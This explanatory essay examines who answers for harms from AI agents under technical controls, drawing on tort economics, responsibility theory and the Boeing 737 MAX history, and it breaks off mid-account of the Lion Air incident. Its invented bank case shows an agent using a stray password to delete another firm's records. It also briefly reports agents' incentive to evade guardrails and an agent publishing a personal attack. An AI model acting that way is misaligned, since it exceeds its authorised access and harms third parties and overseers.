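# Who answers for the risks of an AI system under technical controls, and how access restrictions change the answer

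## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI system that is under technical controls?

Accountability for an AI system is the duty to explain what one did about its risks and to bear the consequences if that was not enough. Technical controls are limits that engineers build into or around the system on who can use it, which requests it will carry out, and which files or networks it can access. Often one company sets these limits and another deploys the system, and either may have to answer for harm that the limits failed to prevent.

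Accountability became a more pressing question with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or other software. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent acts by itself, sometimes on false information. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which reports the concerns of people who govern AI inside companies, lists leaked trade secrets and irreversibly deleted databases as possible results.

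### A bank, an agent and a filter

Suppose a bank pays to use an AI agent that settles disputed invoices with its suppliers. The agent runs on the servers of the developer that trained the model. Every action the agent proposes passes through a filter, a separate piece of software that blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions. The developer writes and updates the list, which the bank cannot read. Before launch, an outside evaluator spent two weeks testing the agent and the filter. The bank told its financial regulator about the plan, and the regulator did not object.

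One night the agent finds a password for a haulage firm's ordering system in a shared folder, where a bank employee had left it. It logs in to check an invoice and deletes four thousand entries that it mistakes for duplicates. The filter allows every deletion because its list of blocked actions doesn't include tidying up records.

The haulage firm asks the bank to pay. The bank points to the filter, which it could not inspect. The developer points to the password, and to a clause in its terms under which customers take the agent as it is. The evaluator replies that nobody asked it to test the agent with a stranger's password lying about. The regulator supervises banks, and it regards whatever a bank buys in as the bank's business. Each of the five could see and change a different part of the arrangement:

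| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's known faults and the filter's rules, but little of the bank's business | The model, the filter, and who may buy access |
| Operator (the bank) | The task, the data and the accounts it gave the agent, but not the filter's rules | The task, the accounts, and whether the agent runs at all |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer let it test, at one date | Its own findings |
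| Regulator | What the bank reports, mostly after the event | The rules and permissions under which the bank works |
| Injured third party (the haulage firm) | The damage | Its own defences |

The invented case follows a real pattern. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, follow a model from the developer, through firms that adapt it, to the operator, and find that no single party has complete information. (They call the operator the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firms in between.) Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while operators know the use but may never hear of the failures. Some of that knowledge is not shared because it is commercially confidential. A supplier may also not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when parts from different firms are combined, as happened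 with the filter and the stray password. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the work. The paper keeps primary responsibility with the operator but argues that regulators should be able to reach suppliers too.

Accountability depends a good deal on how the developer delivers the model. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) finds that when a customer sends requests to a model on the developer's servers, the developer keeps a high level of control and can add technical limits to the legal ones. The customer may lack the expertise to monitor the risks or correct errors in the underlying model. Brown wrote about an earlier generation of models, but a bank using an agent that runs on the developer's servers is in the same position.

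The responsibility of evaluators is harder to define. Brown notes that auditors, law firms and consultancies sometimes contract to manage part of the risk, which gives them a duty of their own. Otherwise they supply information for others to act on. Regulators also depend on information from others. Reed and colleagues describe supervision as mainly retrospective and based on material that the regulated firm provides, and say that the expertise to analyse it may exist only among the staff of the large AI companies. The haulage firm has the least information. Mozilla (2025), presenting research on civil liability for AI, describes an information gap between claimants and companies, and proposes easing the burden of proof and widening access to evidence.

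The parties can end up blaming one another even if none of them is acting in bad faith. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how firms in a modular industry take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Their interests also encourage this. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of a Singapore meeting of industry, government and academics, describes developers as wanting to limit their liability for what customers do with a model, and customers as wanting to avoid liability for whatever they could not control.

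### Causing a harm, having a duty to prevent it, answering for it

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and the quarrel over the haulage firm's records is partly a quarrel between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the point with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson, in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, retells. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. By drinking he was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts then found him responsible for the loss of life and property. The sentences use one word for a duty that came with his post, for a cause of the wreck, and for having to answer afterwards. (Hart's fourth sense, the mental capacity to be responsible at all, matters less for companies.)

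In the bank's case, the agent's deletions, the employee's carelessness with the password and the gaps in the developer's list all contributed to the loss of the records. If any one of them had been absent, the records would have survived. But a storm can cause damage without being to blame, and so can a driver who runs a stop sign during a heart attack, which is Johnson's example. The fact that the agent caused the damage therefore does little to establish who is accountable for it.

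A party has its duties before any harm occurs, and it can breach them even if no harm follows. The bank has a duty to protect passwords. The developer has whatever duty it accepted, or the law gave it, to keep the filter working.

A party can be held accountable after harm occurs even if it did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, a company pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) observe that the accountable party may be one with substantial funds, one able to give explanations, or one at the top of a hierarchy, whether or not it directly caused the harm.

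People who don't want to answer for an AI system can blame the machine. Cooper and colleagues, who include the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, use her phrase "computer as scapegoat" for this. Reed and colleagues describe a similar attempt by the Dutch tax authority. An automated scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its output.

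Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* describes two defences that an AI system's maker might use. The company could argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the damage, or that the AI's unexpected act broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the loss. The article predicts trouble from such defences but does not show that courts have accepted them.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs of AI agents, responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced. It names as candidates the agent's owner, the person whose request triggered the action, the organisation that deployed the agent and the programmers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line. All of them may have helped to cause a harm, but tracing causes will not settle which of them had a duty or which must answer for the harm.

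### Accountability and liability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and asking only who must pay compensation leaves out much that is useful. Accountability is broader than liability, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls it conceptually unsettled. The most workable definition comes from political science. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a court, a parliament, an auditor or anyone else entitled to an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

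Publishing information is not enough to make a developer accountable, since nobody in particular may be able to question the developer about it. A developer that voluntarily publishes a report on the haulage incident but takes no questions has been transparent without being accountable. For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely informing people because it carries the possibility of consequences, even if they don't follow in every case.

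Liability, the legal form of accountability, is an obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Bovens counts legal remedies as one kind of consequence alongside others such as a minister's resignation, a ruined reputation and a veto on the actor's next decision. So a party may be accountable without being liable, or liable without being accountable. If the bank's insurer paid the haulage firm next week in return for silence, the bank would have settled its liability without anyone explaining anything about the filter.

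Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but Cooper and colleagues apply his definition to computer systems by asking who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The bank is accountable to its regulator for how it uses the agent, and perhaps to the haulage firm, in court, for the deletions. The developer is accountable to the bank for whatever the contract promises, but it may not be accountable to anyone for choosing what went on the filter's list.

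### Three kinds of access restriction

An access restriction is any technical limit on who may use a system, what it will do for them, or what it can reach.

Limits on who may use the system apply before anyone uses it. In the example, the developer could issue access keys only to firms whose identity and business it had checked. Some developers also run trusted-access programmes that give vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions.

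Limits on what the system will do apply to everyone who already has access to it. The filter is one of these limits, and it is also a capability restriction because it blocks something the model could otherwise do.

Some controls limit which accounts, files and networks the system can reach. The bank could have given the agent an account that could read supplier records but not change them, and could have blocked its access to the shared folder. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* were especially afraid of agents with "write access", the permission to change or delete data, because some of the damage cannot be undone. One wanted a human to approve any change to machinery settings.

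Different parties usually set these limits. The developer decides who gets a key and what the filter blocks, while the bank decides most of what the agent can reach. Describing the agent as "under technical control" therefore does not identify who controlled it.

A restriction makes harm less likely, but not impossible. Reed and colleagues write that any system of governance can at best mitigate risk, and that training may even give agents an incentive to get round the guardrails. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful actions. If the agent attempts a thousand in a year, ten go through. Law, regulation or contract has to determine who answers for those ten, because the filter's code does not, and a better filter would only reduce their number.

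Restrictions affect an operator's duty. Reed and colleagues conclude that an operator must use technical means to limit what an agent can decide, and cannot rely on a policy of reviewing its decisions. A bank that had blocked access to the folder could show that it had done its part. Whether a developer takes on or sheds responsibility by restricting access depends on the terms of the particular programme.

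### When control and accountability are separate

The general question is what happens when one party holds the technical control and another answers for the risk. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have all had such arrangements, and comparing them requires a definition that does not depend on the technology. Control and accountability are separated for a given risk when a party answers for the risk without the power, information or means to limit it, or when a party has these but does not answer for the risk.

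A party has control over a risk when it has power, information and means. Power is the authority or technical ability to change the system, its limits or its use. Information is what the party knows about the risk or could find out with reasonable effort. Means are the staff, skill, money and time to act on the risk. A party that is held accountable but lacks any of the three has accountability without control. A party that has all three but is not held accountable has control without accountability. An evaluator who has found a fault but cannot change anything is not in this second group, because the evaluator lacks power.

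The bank's case contains both forms of separation between controlling a risk and answering for it. If the law makes the bank answer for a gap in a filter that it could not read or alter, the bank is in much the same position as the operators Reed and colleagues describe, who are liable for risks "they cannot understand or control". If the clause in the developer's terms holds up, the developer controls a risk without having to answer for it. Nissenbaum called this "ownership without liability" in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues trace it to the terms of service that software customers click through. The bank could have found and removed the password, and it answers for that risk, so there is no separation in that case. The test applies to one risk at a time, and a single verdict on "the agent" would hide these differences.

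Several parties can share accountability for an accident without separating it from control, as long as each answers for the part it could limit. Strict liability also keeps accountability and control together if it falls on a party able to reduce the risk, even one that was not at fault in the accident. If nobody compensates the haulage firm, it bears the loss but is not accountable for anything. Its uncompensated loss may be a sign that somebody else has control without accountability.

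The words "could find out" are there because, if only actual knowledge counted, a bank could make itself a victim of separation by switching off its logs. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that carefully monitors its AI collects evidence against itself, while a firm that barely looks can plead ignorance.

The degree of separation also depends partly on bargaining power. Norhashim reports that banks have begun to negotiate specific terms with developers because the law holds banks directly liable for failures and biases in their AI systems. A bank that wins the right to read the filter's list and demand changes reduces the separation, while a small firm that must accept the same developer's standard terms or go without the system does not.

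## Why should the party that controls a risk answer for it?

Two arguments support holding the party that controls a risk accountable for it. The moral argument is that it is unfair to blame people for harm they could neither prevent nor foresee. The economic argument is that a party that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, but this only helps if the party is able to act. The two arguments usually support holding the same party accountable, but they can lead to different conclusions about who should pay when nobody was at fault.

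### Blame requires control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have commonly set two conditions for blame. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known what they were doing or been in a position to find out. Johnson's driver with the heart attack does not meet the first condition, and a nurse who gives the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle does not meet the second. The bank whose agent deleted the haulage firm's records meets both conditions for the stray password, but neither for the gap in the filter.

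People cannot escape blame by making themselves helpless. The drunken captain in Hart's example may have been unable to steer when the storm came, but he was in control when he chose to drink. Likewise, a bank that switches off its logs is still to blame for what it misses, because it chose not to know.

The moral argument is more useful for showing who is not to blame than for working out who should bear a loss. Some accidents happen even though everyone took reasonable care, and someone, if only the victim, still has to bear the loss.

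### The least-cost avoider

*Legal Theory*, an introduction to law and economics, describes accident law as a way to minimise the combined cost of injuries and the precautions against them. On this view, some precautions are too expensive to be worth taking. But people who don't have to pay for their neighbours' injuries will also skip precautions that are worth taking, so the law makes them liable.

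The best-known test of whether a precaution is worth taking comes from an American judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take the precautions is liable if B is less than P times L. The formula assumes that precautions remove the whole risk. Most only reduce it, so the burden of a precaution should be compared with the expected loss it prevents.

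Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of causing a harm that would cost 10 million. The developer could build a lock that stops the agent from taking certain actions. The operator cannot build the lock but could pay staff to supervise the agent.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 200,000 | 200,000 |
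| Developer's lock | 60,000 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 110,000 |
| Operator's supervision | 90,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 190,000 |
| Both | 150,000 | 0.4% | 40,000 | 190,000 |

The lock passes Hand's test because it costs 60,000 and prevents 150,000 of expected harm. Supervision alone also passes, since it costs 90,000 and prevents 100,000. But once the lock is in place, supervision prevents only another 10,000 and is no longer worth its cost. So whether the operator was careless in not supervising the agent depends on whether the developer installed the lock.

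The developer is the least-cost avoider, the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. If the law makes the developer pay for the harm, the developer faces a total cost of 200,000 without the lock and 110,000 with it, so it installs the lock. If the law makes only the operator pay, the operator's best choice is supervision, at a total cost of 190,000. That wastes 80,000 compared with the lock, even though the operator has passed Hand's test.

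Real courts don't have a table like this one. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the objection of the economist Mario Rizzo, who considers efficiency an impossible goal for accident law. He argues that courts cannot reliably identify which party could have avoided an accident more cheaply, because technology changes, it is often unclear what a party could have foreseen, and social cost has no objective measure. He prefers strict liability because it doesn't require courts to answer these questions.

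The objection matters for AI agents, since nobody has a dependable figure for the 2%. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) ask a court to decide only which party was in the best position both to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. This is close to asking who had the power, information and means to limit the risk. Cases in which two parties had similar opportunities to limit it would still be hard. But if only the developer can read and change a filter, a court can identify the better-placed party without knowing any of the probabilities.

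### When a contract can repair the mistake

Even if the law makes the wrong party liable, the developer may still build the lock. The operator expects to spend 190,000 if it relies on supervision. With the lock, its expected liability would be 50,000, so it would gain by paying anything less than 140,000 for the lock. The developer would gain by accepting anything over 60,000. At a price of 100,000, each is better off by 40,000. This is the economist Ronald Coase's famous argument that parties who can bargain at little cost reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes liable.

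The bargain depends on conditions that may not hold for a customer of an AI developer. The operator has to know that such a lock is possible and roughly how well it would work. It must also be able to check that the developer keeps the lock running, and the developer must be willing to negotiate. Negotiating and monitoring must together cost less than the 80,000 to be gained. If one lock would protect all of the developer's customers, each may also wait for another to pay for it.

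The potential victim is not a party to this contract. The operator buys the lock only because it would otherwise have to compensate the victim. If the law held neither company liable, neither would have a financial reason to want the lock.

Putting liability on the developer can fail too. A developer with only 3 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is 60,000 without the lock (2% of 3 million) and 15,000 with it. The lock saves the developer 45,000 but costs 60,000, so the developer skips it, as would any developer with less than 4 million in assets. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", because a court can order it to pay more than it has.

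The total expected cost is then 200,000, slightly higher than if the law had made the operator liable. It would be better to hold a wealthy operator liable, provided it could buy the lock by contract. The economic argument therefore requires the accountable party to have enough to lose and some way to get the precaution taken.

### Rules that bind only one firm

Governments can also set safety standards in advance instead of assigning the cost after an accident. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). A safety standard has to bind somebody, and binding one firm may change what other firms do.

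Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of two firms. An upstream firm builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how safe to make it. A downstream firm then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. In the mathematical model, customers pay more for a safer product, the two firms share the revenue, and each firm's costs rise with the square of its effort. Each firm maximises its own profit. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for either firm, which that firm must meet or abandon the product. If it abandons the product, neither firm earns anything.

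In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in. Let *s* be the safety level that the upstream firm reaches and *t* the final level after the downstream firm's work. If the firms split the revenue equally and every other constant is 1, their profits are:

- upstream firm: *t*/2 − *s*²
- downstream firm: *t*/2 − (*t* − *s*)²

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, which reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the level the firms already reach. The upstream firm can now spend nothing on safety, and the downstream firm will provide the full 0.49 alone because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The upstream firm's profit rises to 0.245. Before the rule, the upstream firm could not gain by spending nothing, because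 the downstream firm would have stopped at 0.25, leaving less revenue to share.

The final product is only slightly less safe in this example, and the main change is who pays. A lower floor would reduce safety more. The formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 works the same way, so a floor of 0.38 would produce a safety level of 0.38, about a quarter lower than with no rule.

The result concerns weak rules, which require no more safety than the firms would have provided anyway. A floor of 1 on the downstream firm alone would double the safety level, but the upstream firm would take all the profit. Laufer and colleagues favour setting suitable floors for both firms. If the upstream firm must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm 1, safety again doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. With these floors, each firm can trust the other to do more. Promises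 alone would not have achieved these gains, because the downstream firm moves last and would profit by breaking its promise.

In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues extend the result to firms that invest in both safety and performance. They prove that some weak rule on the downstream firm will backfire whenever costs follow the same quadratic pattern and the firms would have invested in both without regulation. They also simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares, and found that some rules backfired even when the firms could negotiate how to divide the revenue. This is consistent with the bargain over the lock, because an agreement to share revenue does not oblige anyone to take a particular precaution, whereas the operator in that bargain pays for a specific one. The paper leaves open whether other kinds of contract would do better.

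These results come from a mathematical model, not from data on real companies. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should choose liability, audits or taxes. The result also depends on customers rewarding safety. If they did not, the firms would invest nothing in it without regulation, and a rule could not make matters worse. The results cover only one upstream and one downstream firm, so they leave out competition. Still, the model gives regulators a reason to ask what a developer will stop doing once they place a duty on its customers.

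### Moral crumple zones and double binds

Blame can also fall on an individual employee who had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names such people after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the employee protects the technology's reputation, and with it the people who designed and managed the technology. Elish's main examples are the control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

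She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, and a video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the employee might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and years later, in 2023, the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment.

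The driver had some control, since she had a brake pedal. But Elish cites research showing that people become less attentive as automation does more of the work, and that they are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Uber had given its driver a task that people tend to do badly, and it had much more control over the software than she did.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame in the United States and does not analyse legal liability. Her cases are famous accidents, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. She accepts that the pattern is not universal, and expects it mostly right after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have had time to examine the technology.

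The safety researcher David Woods and his colleagues describe a related problem that exists before any accident. In a responsibility-authority double bind, a person remains responsible for an outcome after losing effective authority over it to a machine or a procedure. Suppose the bank has a clerk approve or reject the agent's proposed deletions, which arrive at two hundred an hour. Her manager faults her for holding up a system that is nearly always right if she rejects a deletion that turns out to have been correct, and for not checking if she approves a harmful one. The bank could free her from the bind by giving her enough time and the authority to stop the agent, or by no longer holding her responsible for individual deletions.

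### Controllers, feedback and many hands

The engineer Nancy Leveson offers a way to work out what each person or organisation could have done. She treats safety as a matter of control exercised through a hierarchy, with legislators and regulators at the top, then company managers, then the staff who run the equipment, and the machine at the bottom. Each level limits the one below through laws, instructions or commands, and needs feedback to tell whether the limits are working.

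On this account, a controller needs a goal, some way to act, some way to observe the results, and a reasonably accurate picture of what it is controlling. Accidents happen when a controller gives a harmful command, fails to give a necessary one, acts at the wrong time or stops too soon. Missing feedback is often the cause. In the bank's case, the developer never heard that its customers' agents were tidying up records, so it had no reason to add a rule about deletions to the filter.

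Leveson's method helps investigators find causes at every level of an organisation, including the levels that a moral crumple zone would hide. She does not intend it for assigning blame, which she thinks gets in the way of learning from accidents. But it can show which parties might have prevented the harm, and so where liability could encourage them to do better.

An investigation of this kind usually finds several contributors. If dozens of people each contributed a little to an accident, none of them may seem to have done enough to deserve the blame. This is the problem of many hands, which Nissenbaum identified in 1996 as one of the barriers to accountability in computing.

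*Carroll Towing* shows how a court can deal with it. In January 1944 a deckhand from the tug *Carroll* and a harbour master employed by the Grace Line, a shipping company, adjusted the ropes on a row of barges. Six barges then broke loose, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have saved her, but nobody knew she was leaking. The attendant employed by her owner, the Conners Company, had been ashore for 21 hours.

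Hand considered the breaking loose and the sinking separately. He did not blame the Conners Company for the ropes, because the two men would have ignored the attendant even if he had been there to protest. But an attendant on board could have found the leak and called for help, so the company had to bear a third of the sinking loss and could recover a third from each of the other two companies. Although all three had contributed to the accident, the court could match each part of it to the parties able to prevent that part, because it knew what everyone had done. That may be harder to establish when the contributors are software suppliers with confidential code.

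### Employers and owners of dangerous things

The law often makes people answer for harm they seem not to have controlled. An employer generally has to pay if an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. People who keep wild animals may have to pay for injuries the animals cause, even if they caged the animals securely. If these rules are fair, control may matter less than the two arguments suggest.

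Employers don't control every movement of their staff, but they choose whom to hire, how to train them and how fast they must work. The usual exception also fits the argument from control. A business does not normally answer for the carelessness of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job. The rule also has an economic reason, which is that most employees, like the developer with 3 million in assets, could not pay for a serious accident, while the employer can pay and can insist on precautions.

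The owner of a dangerous thing has control earlier, when deciding whether to keep it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, shows that people who are liable only for carelessness will take proper care but will engage in a risky activity too much, because they don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care. Suppose the developer has installed the lock, which leaves an expected harm of 50,000, and that a new deployment of the agent would earn it 30,000. Under a negligence rule, the developer has met its duty and goes ahead, although the expected harm exceeds the benefit. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose 20,000 and would not go ahead. Proposals to make AI developers strictly liable draw on the same reasoning.

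Some liability cannot be explained by control at any stage. A legislature may want the party that can best afford it, or best spread the cost among many customers, to compensate victims. This does not conflict with the moral argument, as long as paying compensation doesn't imply blame. But it separates control from accountability and gives up the economic benefit of making a party pay for risks it can reduce.

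### Systems that nobody controls

A more radical objection is that some AI systems leave nobody with enough control to be accountable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) call this "constitutive AI unaccountability" in *No One to Blame*. They mean that the arrangement of people, technology and institutions makes accountability impossible unless that arrangement changes.

They developed a framework from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI specialists. It contains 20 conditions in nine categories. Some are versions of the problem of many hands, including one in which AI agents start other agents and the chain of contributors keeps growing. Another, "nominal responsibility", resembles Woods's double bind, because the person who is formally responsible has no authority to intervene. Other conditions include the opacity of AI models, the speed at which agents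 act and the law's inability to punish software.

Nguyen and colleagues turned each condition into a question and used the questions to assess OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. They found that it met 17 of the 20 conditions. Hundreds of people had contributed to the software, its licence disclaimed all liability, and nobody could shut it down centrally. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer after he rejected its code. The person running the agent remained unidentified for more than a week.

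The count of 17 is weak evidence about AI systems in general. It comes from three public sources on one unusually autonomous product, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of case may have raised the number. They also don't claim that all the conditions are equally serious. Companies could remove some of them with existing methods, such as naming a person responsible for a system, while others would require new laws or different commercial incentives. Accountability is conceptually impossible only when the party being held to account lacks the necessary capacities. An AI system, for example, cannot experience punishment or remorse.

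A human may be able to answer for harm even when an AI system cannot. Nguyen and colleagues write that the person running the OpenClaw agent could have prevented its behaviour, so the difficulty in that case was finding someone who had control. Even if nobody can control an agent once it is running, somebody decided to start it, and a developer that cannot recall a released system could have decided not to release it. For the hardest cases, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making a human party liable regardless of fault or restricting the use of such systems. Both responses rely on the control that people have before a system starts to act.

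The objection is stronger for a project like OpenClaw than for a commercial agent on a developer's servers. Perhaps no single contributor could have prevented the software's release, and the licence gives users a permanent right to run it. That leaves the person who started the agent, who may be hard to find and may be unable to compensate the victim.

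## What happened in aviation when control and responsibility came apart?

Aviation is a good source of evidence on what happens when one party answers for a machine that another controls. Airliners have flown partly under automatic control for decades, and the law long ago divided responsibility for them among manufacturers, airlines, captains and regulators. Accident investigators also publish unusually detailed findings.

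### The usual division of duties

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, a regulator's approval of the design. The manufacturer still has duties for the design while the model is in service, including reporting dangerous faults. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery (Airways, 2026). After delivery, the airline maintains the aircraft and trains its pilots.

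American regulations make the captain "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft during a flight and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency, the captain may break any other flight rule to the extent the emergency requires.

Courts kept the pilot's duties in place when autopilots took over part of the flying. After a mid-air collision involving a military plane on autopilot, a federal court in Ohio held in 1949 that the plane's pilot still had to keep a constant lookout. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the technical, social and legal history of aircraft autopilot and car cruise control. They found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automation replaced more of what humans did. They expected no legal crisis over driverless cars, but they wanted liability rules to take more account of designers and engineers, who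 know far more about a system than its buyers do. Elish later drew on this history to develop the idea of the moral crumple zone.

Under delegated certification, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's staff make some of the safety findings about an aircraft on its behalf. The best account of how this worked at Boeing is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. According to the review, most aviation authorities delegate because manufacturers have expertise that the authorities need. The FAA office that supervised the Boeing employees acting for the agency also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

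Delegation doesn't relieve the FAA of its duty to certify only safe designs. But victims generally cannot sue it for certifying an aircraft carelessly, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1984, in a case involving the Brazilian airline Varig, that the law protects the government from such claims. The FAA answers mainly to Congress and government auditors.

### How MCAS worked, and how Boeing changed it

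The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines in a different position on the wing, which affected how it handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the aircraft that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. When the sensor showed a large angle during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots, and no light indicated that MCAS was the cause.

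The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could counter the movement with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues Boeing had to fix.

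Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns that airline passengers hardly ever experience. That version acted only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speeds. Boeing dropped the acceleration requirement for those conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed. Without the acceleration requirement, one faulty sensor could trigger the larger movement repeatedly.

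The Boeing engineers who assessed the risk counted on the pilots to correct a false activation. Drawing on FAA guidance, they assumed that a crew would recognise the movement and react within about four seconds. They therefore classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic". FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had rated the hazard as catastrophic.

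Boeing had some evidence that the assumption was wrong. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond, and the result was rated catastrophic. A real crew could also expect several alarms at once, because a false angle-of-attack reading disrupts other instruments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questions whether certification adequately considered how such alarms, and the shock of an emergency, slow people down.

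### What the pilots and the regulator did not know

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS, flight-control software unfamiliar to pilots, out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. Boeing wanted airlines to move their pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. Describing MCAS in the manual might have led the FAA to require that training.

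The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not know how much MCAS had changed. In November 2016 Forkner told a colleague that he had just discovered in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speeds, and that he had therefore unknowingly lied to regulators. Other FAA staff who took part in test flights did know about the low-speed version.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the same problem on the engineering side. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments when it changed MCAS, and no document sent to the FAA evaluated MCAS as one complete system. The FAA had delegated most of the approvals for the MAX to Boeing and had too few specialists on the project, some of whom had little experience with key parts of the design. As a result, the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and could not independently judge whether Boeing's checks were sufficient.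 The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

The reviewers wrote that even extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the regulator stays engaged. A committee appointed by the US Transportation Department was even more favourable in January 2020 and recommended keeping the system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was much more critical, accusing the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and blaming Boeing's influence over the agency. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republicans on the committee called it partisan. However, both the House committee and the Joint Authorities Technical Review say the FAA knew too little about MCAS.

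### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The replacement was a used part that a Florida repair firm had rebuilt and miscalibrated. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew did so and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

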